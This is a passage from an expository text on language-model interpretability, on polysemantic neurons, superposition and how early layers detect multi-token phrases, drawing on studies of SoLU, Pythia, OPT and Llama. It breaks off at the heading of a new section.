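Elhage and colleagues found neurons near the output that seemed to spell out words. One in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", helping to produce "st" + "rag" + "glers". Another fired on "n" and raised "app", on the way to "n" + "app" + "ies". They compared such neurons to extra entries in the output vocabulary that become available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions. On this reading, the model already represents the word "stragglers", and the neuron converts that representation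 into the next token.

A simpler explanation is that the neuron has learned which token tends to follow "st", like a table of frequent bigrams. Keeping "st" fixed and changing the text before it could distinguish the two explanations. A neuron that spells out "stragglers" should fire when the context makes that word likely, but not when it makes "strong" likely. The early examples need a similar check, since the "Trending" neuron detects the whole word only if it does not fire on "ing" after other beginnings. The evaluators in the blinded test saw few such counterexamples because they read only passages in which the neuron fired strongly.

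### The trouble with strongest examples

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that people can find patterns in the examples that activate a unit most strongly, even when the unit has no single meaning. BERT is a Google language model that reads whole sentences at once, and the "neurons" in this study were entries of its final-layer vector, not MLP neurons. Among sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora, one entry responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the same entry seemed to detect historical events or sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

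Two annotators agreed that the top ten sentences shared a pattern for 80% of the entries they examined. They also agreed on a pattern for 82% of randomly chosen directions, which have no special role in the network, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. In this study, a recognisable pattern in the top examples was therefore not evidence that an entry was a natural unit of the model.

The human tendency to see patterns is less of a problem for the SoLU comparison than for a list of examples. The evaluators applied the same rule to both kinds of model without knowing which was which, and they rejected most of the ordinary neurons, so this tendency can't explain the gap between 35% and 60%. But the test covered only strong activations, and the two-tier hypothesis implies that SoLU models keep their other features in the weak ones.

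Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that the measure was probably a poor guide for anyone trying to build monosemantic models. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong activations tidy.

*Towards Monosemanticity*, a later Anthropic paper by a team that included a few of the same researchers, used a stricter method. A blinded annotator scored neurons and features using examples from the full range of activation strengths. The median neuron of the ordinary one-layer model scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form even a hypothesis about what it represented. The median score for the sparse autoencoder's features was 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. These scores aren't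 comparable with the earlier 35%, because the rubric was different and covered more than the activations.

Bricken and colleagues also explained why they had given up on redesigning the architecture. They had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. This happens because a neuron with two meanings can produce better predictions than a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about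 0.69.

Neurons with several meanings are also common in commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and found that they typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

The survey is still some evidence about layers. If a neuron fires strongly on "die" in German text and not in English text, the layer distinguishes the two, even if other inputs make the neuron fire weakly. That is enough for the two-stage picture, which concerns which features exist at which depth and doesn't require each feature to have its own neuron. The SoLU formula also doesn't include depth, so it doesn't obviously explain why word-assembling neurons would appear early and word-spelling neurons late.

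Selection is the greater worry, because patterns of specific tokens are easy to spot in highlighted text, while a feature that takes an hour to understand would never enter the survey. The survey also misses the features that SoLU models spread over many neurons, and nobody knows how those are distributed over the layers. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* raised the related question of whether the features that get their own neurons are the most common or important ones. If they are, the survey would have missed most rare phrases, which make up most of what detokenization has to handle.

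An automated study gives some support to the idea that early neurons respond to simple token patterns. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) builds a graph of the token sequences that trigger a neuron, using the passages that activate it most. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, the graphs had high precision and recall in early layers, meaning they raised few false alarms and missed few activations, and both measures fell gradually with depth. Short token sequences therefore describe early neurons better than late ones. But the graphs are also built from each neuron's strongest examples, and the model again used SoLU.

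### What the picture predicts

The survey can't establish that ordinary models work this way, but it leads to predictions that researchers can check without using SoLU or relying on neurons' strongest examples. The predictions are partly independent. For instance, evidence for early detokenization wouldn't show that late layers retokenize.

1. **Phrase detection.** Early layers of ordinary models contain neurons, or groups of neurons, that respond to a particular word or phrase and not to the same tokens in other combinations. Such responses are more common in early layers than in later ones.
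2. **Word assembly.** After the early layers, the last token of a split word carries much the same representation as the intact word would. If a researcher blocks the flow of information from the earlier pieces in those layers, this representation fails to form.
3. **Abstraction in the middle.** Middle layers depend less than early or late ones on exactly which tokens spell out a meaning.
4. **Spelling out.** The model represents a word of several tokens before it has produced them all, and late neurons raise the next piece only when the context calls for that word.
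5. **Order and boundaries.** These changes occur in the same order in different models, and fairly distinct groups of layers carry them out. If every layer did a little of each job, talk of stages would be misleading even if all the individual neurons were real.

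## How a group of polysemantic neurons can identify one phrase

If a neuron fires on several unrelated phrases, its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. A group of neurons that all fire on the same phrase can identify it if the other phrases they fire on differ from neuron to neuron, and this requires only adding their activations and comparing the sum to a threshold.

### One neuron as an AND gate

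Once attention has copied in the previous token, the idealised neuron described earlier can detect "social security" with a weight of 1 for each word and a bias of −1. "Social" has a different direction in the residual stream when it is the previous token than when it is the current one, so the neuron outputs 0 for "security social".

The weights don't have to be exactly 1. With positive weights u and v and a bias of −t, the neuron detects the phrase if t is at least as large as each weight but smaller than their sum. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) calls this soft Boolean logic. A neuron can detect a three-token phrase the same way, with three weights of 1 and a bias of −2.

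Suppose the same neuron also has weights of 1 for a previous "prime" and a current "factors". It now fires on "prime factors", but also on the accidental mixes "social factors" and "prime security". No other choice of weights solves this. Let the four weights be s for "social", e for "security", p for "prime" and f for "factors". If the neuron fires on both real phrases, then s + e and p + f are each greater than t, so

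(s + f) + (p + e) = (s + e) + (p + f) > 2t

At least one of the two mixes must therefore also exceed t. If a single neuron adds up evidence about two words and detects two phrases with no word in common, it must also fire on a mix of them.

### Only one phrase of a given length ends at each token

Phrases suit shared neurons because they exclude one another. Gurnee and colleagues explain why this matters by distinguishing alternating interference from simultaneous interference.

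Alternating interference occurs when feature B is present and feature A is absent, but A gets a small false reading. A threshold can remove this reading because it is smaller than a true one. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present. A's reading should then be the same as when A is present alone, and it should still be zero when only B is present. Meeting both requirements with a simple threshold is much harder.

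Suppose two independent features are each present at one token in 1,000. Exactly one of them is present at about two tokens in 1,000, and both are present at one in a million. If each feature becomes ten times rarer, the benefit of representing it falls by a factor of ten. Alternating interference, which occurs when only one feature is present, also falls by a factor of ten, so it stays in proportion to the benefit. Simultaneous interference, which occurs when both are present, falls by a factor of 100 and becomes negligible.

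Phrases of the same length can't interfere with each other at a single token, because only one bigram, for example, ends there. Phrases of different lengths can end at the same token, as the bigram "York City" and the trigram "New York City" do. An attention head that later combines information from several positions can also pick up several phrases at once, even if they are the same length.

### Three neurons that share one phrase

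Suppose three neurons all respond to "social security". Neuron 1 also responds to "prime factors", neuron 2 to "hot dog" and neuron 3 to "red tape". Each has weights of 1 for the words in its two phrases and a bias of −1.

| Last two tokens | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hot dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
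| red tape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| prime security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| social media | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three neurons are polysemantic, but only "social security" activates all of them. If a neuron in a later layer adds the three activations and a bias of −2, it outputs 1 for "social security" and 0 for every other row.

The three neurons can pass on this sum through the residual stream. If each neuron's output weights include the direction for "social security", that direction receives three units when the phrase is present and at most one otherwise. The other phrases need their own groups, so "prime factors" might use neurons 1, 4 and 5. When "social security" is present, neuron 1 then gives "prime factors" a false score of 1, which a threshold also removes.

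### How many phrases 100 neurons can identify

A layer of 100 neurons contains 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 groups of three. Two different groups share at most two neurons. If each phrase activated its own group, that phrase would score 3 on its group, one point for each active neuron, and any other phrase would score at most 2.

Accidental mixes of words from different phrases can cause errors because words recur across phrases. If every word belonged to only one phrase, a mix of two phrases would activate only the neurons that belong to both groups, which is at most two. But suppose the group for "social security" is neurons 1, 2 and 3. "Prime factors" uses neuron 1, "risk factors" uses neuron 2 and "key factors" uses neuron 3, each along with two neurons outside that group. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 then all have weights for both "social" and "factors", so "social factors" scores 3, the same as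 "social security".

Such errors build up quickly. Suppose phrases combine 1,000 possible first words with 1,000 possible second words, every word occurs in equally many phrases, and each phrase gets a random group of three neurons. The last column gives the expected number of second words that, after "social", would wrongly produce a score of 3 for "social security".

| Phrases stored | Phrases per word | False matches after "social" |
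|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 17 |
| 161,700 | about 162 | about 980 |

In the last row, each neuron serves 4,851 phrases and has a weight for more than 99% of the words, so almost any pair of words activates almost every neuron. This way of reading the neurons limits the layer to a few thousand phrases, a small fraction of the number of groups.

Reading more neurons can raise that number. With 10,000 phrases stored, "social security" activates its own three neurons and, by accident, five or six others. A later layer could read all eight or nine, and a wrong word would then rarely activate the whole set. The design by Hänni and colleagues does this by averaging every neuron connected to both inputs.

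The limit on computation that Adler and Shavit proved applies to every read-out. Under the same rough assumption about its constant as before, the limit is about 1,500 ANDs for 100 neurons, also far below 161,700.

### Whether training produces such groups

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for groups like these in a small network trained by ordinary gradient descent. The network had 16 neurons and 16 on/off inputs, which were divided into eight fixed pairs. Its task was to detect whether both inputs in any pair were on.

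The network learned overlapping groups of neurons. Inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair, and both had positive weights on the same six neurons. One of the six, neuron 4, responded to four different pairs. Inputs 3 and 4, which belonged to different pairs, had only two positively weighted neurons in common. These neurons had strongly negative biases, as the AND gate requires. Unlike the three-neuron example, the network also had neurons whose firing counted as evidence against a match. One of them fired on the mix of inputs 3 and 4 and cancelled part of the false signal.

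The network used overlapping groups even though its 16 neurons were enough to give each of the eight pairs a neuron of its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that this happened because there are many more solutions with overlapping groups than without them, so training is more likely to find a solution with overlap.

A harder test used networks with 32 inputs, trained to detect combinations of four. Errors in training began to build up when the number of combinations reached the number of neurons. Accidental mixes were especially common in this test because half of the examples were near misses, with three of the four inputs present. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that trained networks get anywhere near the theoretical capacity.

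In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network to compute more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 neurons and had to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, each of which was zero 98% of the time. When trained with the usual squared error, it computed only half of the functions. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well.

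Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. To check that the choice of neurons identified the input, the researchers placed one input's activations on another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output was then the one for the second input. Overlaps between the groups of neurons still caused false signals, which the network limited by making all its outputs about 19% too small.

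The loss function therefore affects whether a network learns to share neurons for computation. Language models train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct next token. The experiment doesn't show which of the two solutions that loss would favour.

Trained networks may also share neurons in other ways. Theoretical designs generally connect each neuron to only a few inputs, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs.

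Gibson's blog post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a small network that is closer to the three-neuron example. A Bloom filter is a data structure that stores each item by switching on a few bits assigned to it in a list. To check whether an item is stored, a program checks whether all its bits are on. False alarms occur when other items together switched on the same bits, much as three phrases ending in "factors" together caused the false match for "social factors". The trained network assigned each token a similar sparse pattern, although Gibson cautions that such a small network provides little direct evidence about larger models.

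### Packing features around a circle

The three-neuron example explains how neurons can share phrases, but it doesn't predict anything unusual about the size of their weights. For that, Gurnee and colleagues use an idealised construction that stores any number of mutually exclusive features in just two dimensions. It extends the pentagon from the toy models to n arrows, evenly spaced around a circle of radius α:

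wᵢ = α(cos(2πi/n), sin(2πi/n))

If feature i is present, the stream holds wᵢ. A separate neuron reads each feature j, using wⱼ as its input weights and a bias b:

ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + b) = ReLU(α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b)

The reading should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for all the others. For the feature itself, the cosine is 1, so α² + b = 1. The strongest interference reaches the two neighbouring features, and the bias must cancel it, so α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0. Features further round the circle have smaller cosines, and the ReLU sets their readings to zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

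α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

As n grows, neighbouring arrows become almost parallel, and the difference between a true reading and a false one shrinks. The neuron needs large weights to magnify this difference and a large negative bias to subtract what the two readings share. For large n, α is about 0.225n and b is about −0.051n².

| Features in two dimensions | Length of input weights (α) | Bias (b) | Weakest feature the neuron can detect |
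|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.447 | 31% of full strength |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | 81% |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 225 | −50,660 | 99.998% |

Large input weights combined with large negative biases are therefore a possible trace of superposition, which researchers can look for without knowing what any neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues summarise the trace by multiplying the bias by the length of the input weights. In this construction, the product falls from −0.54 for five features to about −11,400 for 100. (The formula printed in their appendix gives only b, but b also becomes more negative as n grows.)

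The trace in the weights is suggestive at best. The construction uses one neuron to read each feature, so the features share residual stream dimensions but no neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expect neurons that do share features to remove interference the same way, but they don't derive this. They also acknowledge that something else could produce the same weights.

The scale of a neuron's weights is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the product 100 times larger. The same is roughly true of GELU neurons with large inputs. In models without MLP biases, such as Llama, the trace can't appear in this form.

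### Features that don't fit the scheme

The circle works only when exactly one feature is present. Suppose it holds 100 features, and two neighbours are present at once. Their arrows add up to one nearly twice as long, while the bias stays the same. The readings for the two present features become about 507 instead of 1, and 32 absent features also get positive readings. Groups of neurons fail less severely, but two phrases present together could activate all the neurons that identify a third.

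Graded features, such as the height of an object, can be misread even when only one is present. On the circle of 100, a feature at half strength gives no reading. At 101% of full strength, its reading is about 6, and each of its neighbours has a reading of about 5. More generally, a small amount of one feature can look the same as interference from a large amount of another.

Phrases avoid this problem because they are either present or absent. "Social security" is just two tokens, so there is a clear gap between the neuron's input when the phrase is present and when it is not.

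Experiments on toy models fit this contrast. Gurnee and colleagues note that the models Elhage and colleagues studied tended to fit no more than five continuous features into two dimensions, while those in a later study fit many more binary ones. The binary features were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of being binary from the effect of being mutually exclusive.

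Properties of a whole document are hard to represent with shared neurons for two reasons. "This text is in French" is true at every token of a French document, so the feature occurs alongside every phrase in the document. A model may also have to combine many small clues to recognise the language, which makes the feature behave more like a probability than a yes-or-no fact. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected such features to be important enough, and hard enough to represent with shared neurons, to justify a neuron each.

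A document-wide feature can still help other features share neurons. In an example from the same paper, each of 100 neurons responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text rarely occur together, and the residual stream may already encode which kind the current text is. A later layer could combine that information with a neuron's activation to determine which of the two features is present.

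## Evidence that early-layer neurons detect word sequences

Groups of polysemantic neurons can in theory identify phrases, and small networks sometimes learn to use such groups. To find out whether full language models do the same, Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that track any of more than 100 features. These features included parts of speech, programming languages, facts about people, and 21 two-word compounds such as "social security", "prime factors" and "living room".

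### Probes that use only a few neurons

The team used k-sparse probes, which predict a feature from at most k neurons in a layer. With k = 1, they looked for the single neuron that best predicts the feature.

Finding the best group of neurons is hard because one layer of Pythia 1B contains about 92 billion possible groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore relied mostly on shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature. Another trains a probe on many neurons, discards those with the smallest weights, and repeats until only k remain. For small k, the team also ran an exact search over the 50 most promising neurons, but it did little better than the shortcuts.

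Each probe's F1 score combines the share of real cases it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect probe scores 1. Averaged over models and features, a probe on the best single neuron in the best layer scored about 0.83, while a probe on eight random neurons scored 0.76.

For each compound, the team collected 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first word, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second. The probe read the activations at the last token. A neuron that detected only "security" would respond to all 2,000 "social security" passages, but also to the 4,000 in which another word preceded "security". Its F1 would be 0.5, so a neuron has to respond to the combination to score well.

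### Neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases

For every compound, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from these near misses. When the team tested them on a much wider range of text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams, so they were not the dedicated phrase detectors they had first appeared to be.

Neuron 111 in Layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, for example, fires on "prime factors", but also on "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would probably have called it a detector for a German word fragment.

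The phrase "social security" provides the clearest evidence that such neurons work as a group. The team found three neurons in the same layer that fire on the phrase and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on other inputs, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They gave similar examples for all 21 compounds from Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, and believe these are the first demonstration of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

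The model may use more than three neurons for a phrase. In the layers the researchers examined, even the fiftieth-best neuron for a compound predicted it fairly well. As they let a probe use more neurons, its error fell steadily up to a point and then stopped falling. They suggest this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses.

However, the researchers did the adding themselves and did not test whether later layers use the same sum. One could test this by ablating the three neurons together and measuring how much predictions after "social security" worsen.

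Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusive demonstration of superposition would also have to identify more features than neurons. Their 21 compounds are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer. They observed polysemantic neurons that jointly identify a phrase, and inferred superposition from the earlier argument that a model has more to recognise than it has neurons.

### Could the phrase be a combination of simpler features?

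A feature can also involve several neurons because it consists of simpler features, each with its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call this composition. For instance, a model might have no neuron for athletes but separate neurons for types of athlete, such as baseball players and footballers. A probe for "athlete" would then do badly with one neuron and well with five, although no neuron is polysemantic. Researchers can recognise this by checking which neurons fire together, since each athlete would activate only one.

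The check fails when a feature requires several simpler ones at once. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would fire together, as neurons in superposition do.

"Social security" could in principle work the same way. Suppose one neuron responded to government programmes, another to retirement and a third to American institutions. All three would fire on the phrase, and few other phrases would activate all of them, so the sum of their activations would distinguish it from most other phrases. The near-perfect separation therefore fits both explanations.

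The other inputs that activate each neuron distinguish composition from superposition. Under composition, these inputs should share a meaning. "Prime factors", "International Coven" and "Schönhe" all activate neuron 111 but have no obvious connection, so superposition better explains this neuron. Layer 1 is also too early for much composition, because in Pythia its MLP can build only on the token embedding and the output of Layer 0.

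Probe scores can also be misleading. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of titles in scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations and the rest were section headings. The score was high because headings were rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples.

### The pattern in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for superposition without choosing any phrases in advance. Their circle construction predicts that superposition produces large input weights with large negative biases. They measured this pattern for every neuron in all seven models and found it was much stronger in the early layers. They concluded that roughly the first 25% of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

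This evidence covers every neuron, but it is indirect, and we can't tell from it which features share the neurons. In Pythia 1B, the first quarter of the layers is Layers 0 to 3, and the MLP in Layer 0 sees only the current token. If the neurons in Layer 0 have the same pattern of weights, phrase detection can't be the cause there. The features that share those neurons might instead be properties of single tokens, such as spelling, language or grammatical role.

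### Neurons reserved for particular tokens

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found early-layer neurons with much narrower responses in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, which often makes a neuron's activation exactly zero, so the researchers could record whether each neuron was on or off.

"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" calls a neuron a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time when any of up to five tokens appears, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons out of about 2.4 million. Most detected variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather" with and without a space in front. No single layer detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together detected over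 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not.

For more than 80% of the token detectors, the output weights pointed away from the token that triggered the neuron. The "weather" neuron, for example, raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowered the score of "weather" itself. Some early neurons therefore help remove the current token from the residual stream while adding information about what might follow. This fits the idea that the stream gradually changes from representing the input to representing a prediction.

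Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to particular three-token sequences. Larger models had more of them, and the number of sequences they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. But a neuron could respond to up to 50 different sequences and still count, so one that detects a single rare word could qualify if the word appeared in no more than 50 contexts. This weakens the count as evidence of phrase detection.

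Voita and colleagues interpret their results in almost the opposite way to Gurnee and colleagues. They argue that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, so some of these patterns can have dedicated neurons, while later layers handle too many concepts for that. Gurnee and colleagues expect neurons to be shared most in early layers, because there are so many possible phrases.

Both studies can be partly right. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, few enough that a large model could have dedicated neurons for many of them, but there are billions of possible phrases. The two studies also selected different neurons. A neuron that fires on hundreds of unrelated phrases would fail Voita's test, so a count of token detectors can't show how common shared neurons are. Theoretical work by Scherlis and colleagues also allows for both dedicated and shared neurons in the same layer.

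In some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of neurons. Voita and colleagues point out that these neurons may detect patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens, for instance, would have only about an 18% chance of appearing. But a neuron that responded to hundreds of such phrases would probably have fired at least once, so most of the silent neurons probably do not respond to that many.

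Some silent neurons may be an accident of training. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input, it gets no gradient that could revive it. Architecture also matters. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies LayerNorm after each block instead of before it, had no silent neurons and few neurons with narrow responses.

### Neurons that respond to the wider text

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to the kind of text a token appears in. These context neurons were mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in Layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Others respond to French text or to documents from the US patent office. Unlike the compound neurons, each context neuron appeared to have a single meaning.

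Ablating a context neuron mainly harmed predictions in the kind of text it detects. The effect of ablating one French neuron fell from 8% in the smallest model to 0.2% in the largest, which roughly matches the 43-fold increase in the number of neurons. Larger models may therefore spread the same task over more neurons, but comparing one neuron from each model can't establish that.

Detecting compound words took about the same number of neurons at every model size, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn them. Other features varied with model size. Single neurons for some facts about people appeared only in the larger models, and a general feature such as "all capital letters" might split into narrower ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online.

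Context neurons also occur outside the middle layers. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to properties of the surrounding text. They can do this because GPT-2's first MLP, unlike Pythia's, reads the residual stream after attention.

Gibson found the neurons mainly by analysing the model's weights. Six attention heads in the first layer spread their attention widely, and their scores depend only weakly on which tokens are present. The softmax divides each token's score by a total over all positions, and for these heads the total stays fairly stable. Gibson measured this total on one sample text and treated it as constant. Each earlier token's contribution to a neuron's input then depends only on the token and its position, so ranking the vocabulary by contribution shows what kind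 of text the neuron responds to.

For neuron 704, the tokens at one end of the ranking included "British", "favour" and "colour", while those at the other end included "Texas", "favor" and "color". The neuron evidently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Matching pairs of spellings at opposite ends are unlikely to be a coincidence, even though people can see patterns in any list of 50 tokens.

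Gibson did the analysis with "the" as the current token, so it doesn't rule out that the same neurons also detect phrases. But it shows that a first-layer neuron can depend on much more than the last two or three tokens. Some early neurons don't depend on the words at all. In the smallest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found ten neurons in Layer 1 that fire only at certain positions in the text and together cover every position.

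These findings are evidence against the claim that early neurons only detect n-grams. They better fit the original, broader meaning of detokenization, which includes distinguishing between uses of the same token.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

Recognising a phrase helps a model only if it can then retrieve facts about it. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B does this for athletes with two-token names, such as "Michael Jordan". Their series of posts, *Fact Finding*, covered about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players.

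The team reduced the process to the MLPs in Layers 2 to 6. This reduced model took the sum of a vector for the surname and a vector for the first name, which earlier attention heads had copied from the previous position, and produced a score for each of the three sports. It identified the right sport 86% of the time, so these layers turn a combination of tokens into knowledge about a person.

The simplest explanation the team considered resembles the three-neuron example. Each neuron would compute an AND on the names of several athletes and directly add all the facts the model has stored about them. Different athletes would activate different groups of neurons, so the correct facts would add up while the errors mostly canceled out. The team called this single-step detokenization, and three of its predictions failed.

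Performance fell when the researchers blocked the connections between the five MLPs, especially those leading from Layer 2. This suggests that the MLPs use one another's results, which they would not need if every neuron worked directly from the names. The researchers also ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. For almost every pair of facts, a neuron's effect on one was a very poor predictor of its effect on the other, whereas neurons working directly from the name should matter for every fact about him.

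The third test examined whether the neurons that supply the sport compute the AND themselves. The researchers measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the two parts would predict:

excess = (both names) − (first name only) − (surname only) + (neither)

| What the neuron computes | Both names | First name only | Surname only | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
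| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

They compared the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinearity to exclude any AND the neuron had received from an earlier layer. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the total effect came from ANDs that neurons computed themselves and passed directly to the attention head that reads out the sport. The researchers warn that this experiment involved many subjective choices. Still, all three results suggest that the model goes through intermediate steps.

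They also tested a two-step explanation called hash and lookup. First, the model gives each full name its own direction, almost unrelated to the directions of other names that share a word with it. Later layers then look up the sport. This would prevent accidental mixes, because one neuron could then detect both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" without firing on "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan".

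The results gave some support for the first step. If an MLP handled first names and surnames separately and added the results, its outputs for two real names would have the same sum as its outputs for the two mixed names made by swapping their surnames. Trained MLPs went about 60–70% of the way towards removing this equality, compared with only 20–40% for MLPs with shuffled weights, so training seems to have made the layers better at telling combinations apart.

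However, the computation did not divide strictly into two steps. The early MLPs produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although a pure hashing step should treat them alike. Probes also got better at recovering the sport gradually across layers rather than in one sudden transition, though they improved markedly between Layers 4 and 5.

One neuron in Layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It fired more on baseball players than on other athletes, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fired on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping", so it probably had several meanings.

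The researchers thought they had mostly failed to explain how the layers work. They could not identify the intermediate results or say which neurons store a given athlete's sport. Their findings don't contradict the evidence from "social security", because recognising a name and retrieving a fact about it are different tasks. Neurons in one layer could recognise the name, and later layers could use the result to find the sport. But finding a few neurons whose sum identifies a phrase at most begins to explain how the layers work.

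### Features from learned dictionaries

A probe can find only features that a researcher has thought of. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because they learn their own list of directions, called a dictionary. Transcoders are similar, but they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a long list of features that are rarely active.

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a sparse autoencoder recovered many features that each represent a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical text. Detokenization in the broader sense predicts features of this kind.

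The Google DeepMind team cautions that if the residual stream already represents "the" and "mathematical text" separately, a nonlinear MLP will tend to respond distinctly to the combination, even if no later layer uses that response. A dictionary could therefore contain a feature for "social security" even though the model never uses the phrase as a unit. Ablating the feature would help show whether the model uses it.

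Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it doesn't show how many features a model has either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for the same small Gemma model. They also note that dictionaries reproduce a model's activations imperfectly and may split one feature into several. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for "social" might stop firing in "social security" because a feature for the whole phrase fires instead.

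### Whether neurons are still useful units

Arora and colleagues compared dictionary features with ordinary neurons as building blocks for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They estimated each neuron's effect on this preference, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set the rest to their average activations.

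About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because they treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, although the output weights have already mixed the neurons' activations together at that point. Using the activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder circuits.

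Despite this result, the neurons can still have more than one meaning. Llama's neurons can activate positively or negatively, and the two can mean different things. One neuron in Layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A small circuit can still explain a narrow task because the test sentences never trigger most of its neurons' other meanings. We would expect this from superposition, where few neurons matter for any one input and many inputs share each neuron.

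The agreement task also provides little evidence about phrase detection, since its most influential neurons were mainly in the middle and late layers. A second task also involved some early-layer neurons. Researchers at Anthropic had used transcoders to trace how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, and had found groups of features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, among others. Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons with similar roles in Llama. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

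They selected 23 of the 257 neurons in this circuit by hand, using automatically generated descriptions. Only two of the 23 were in the Dallas group. According to the descriptions, the one in Layer 0 responds mainly to Houston, and the one in Layer 5 responds to various places in Texas. Neither identifies Dallas by itself, so that information must come from a combination of neurons or from the token's embedding, which remains in the residual stream.

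## How attention and the MLP join word pieces in the first layers

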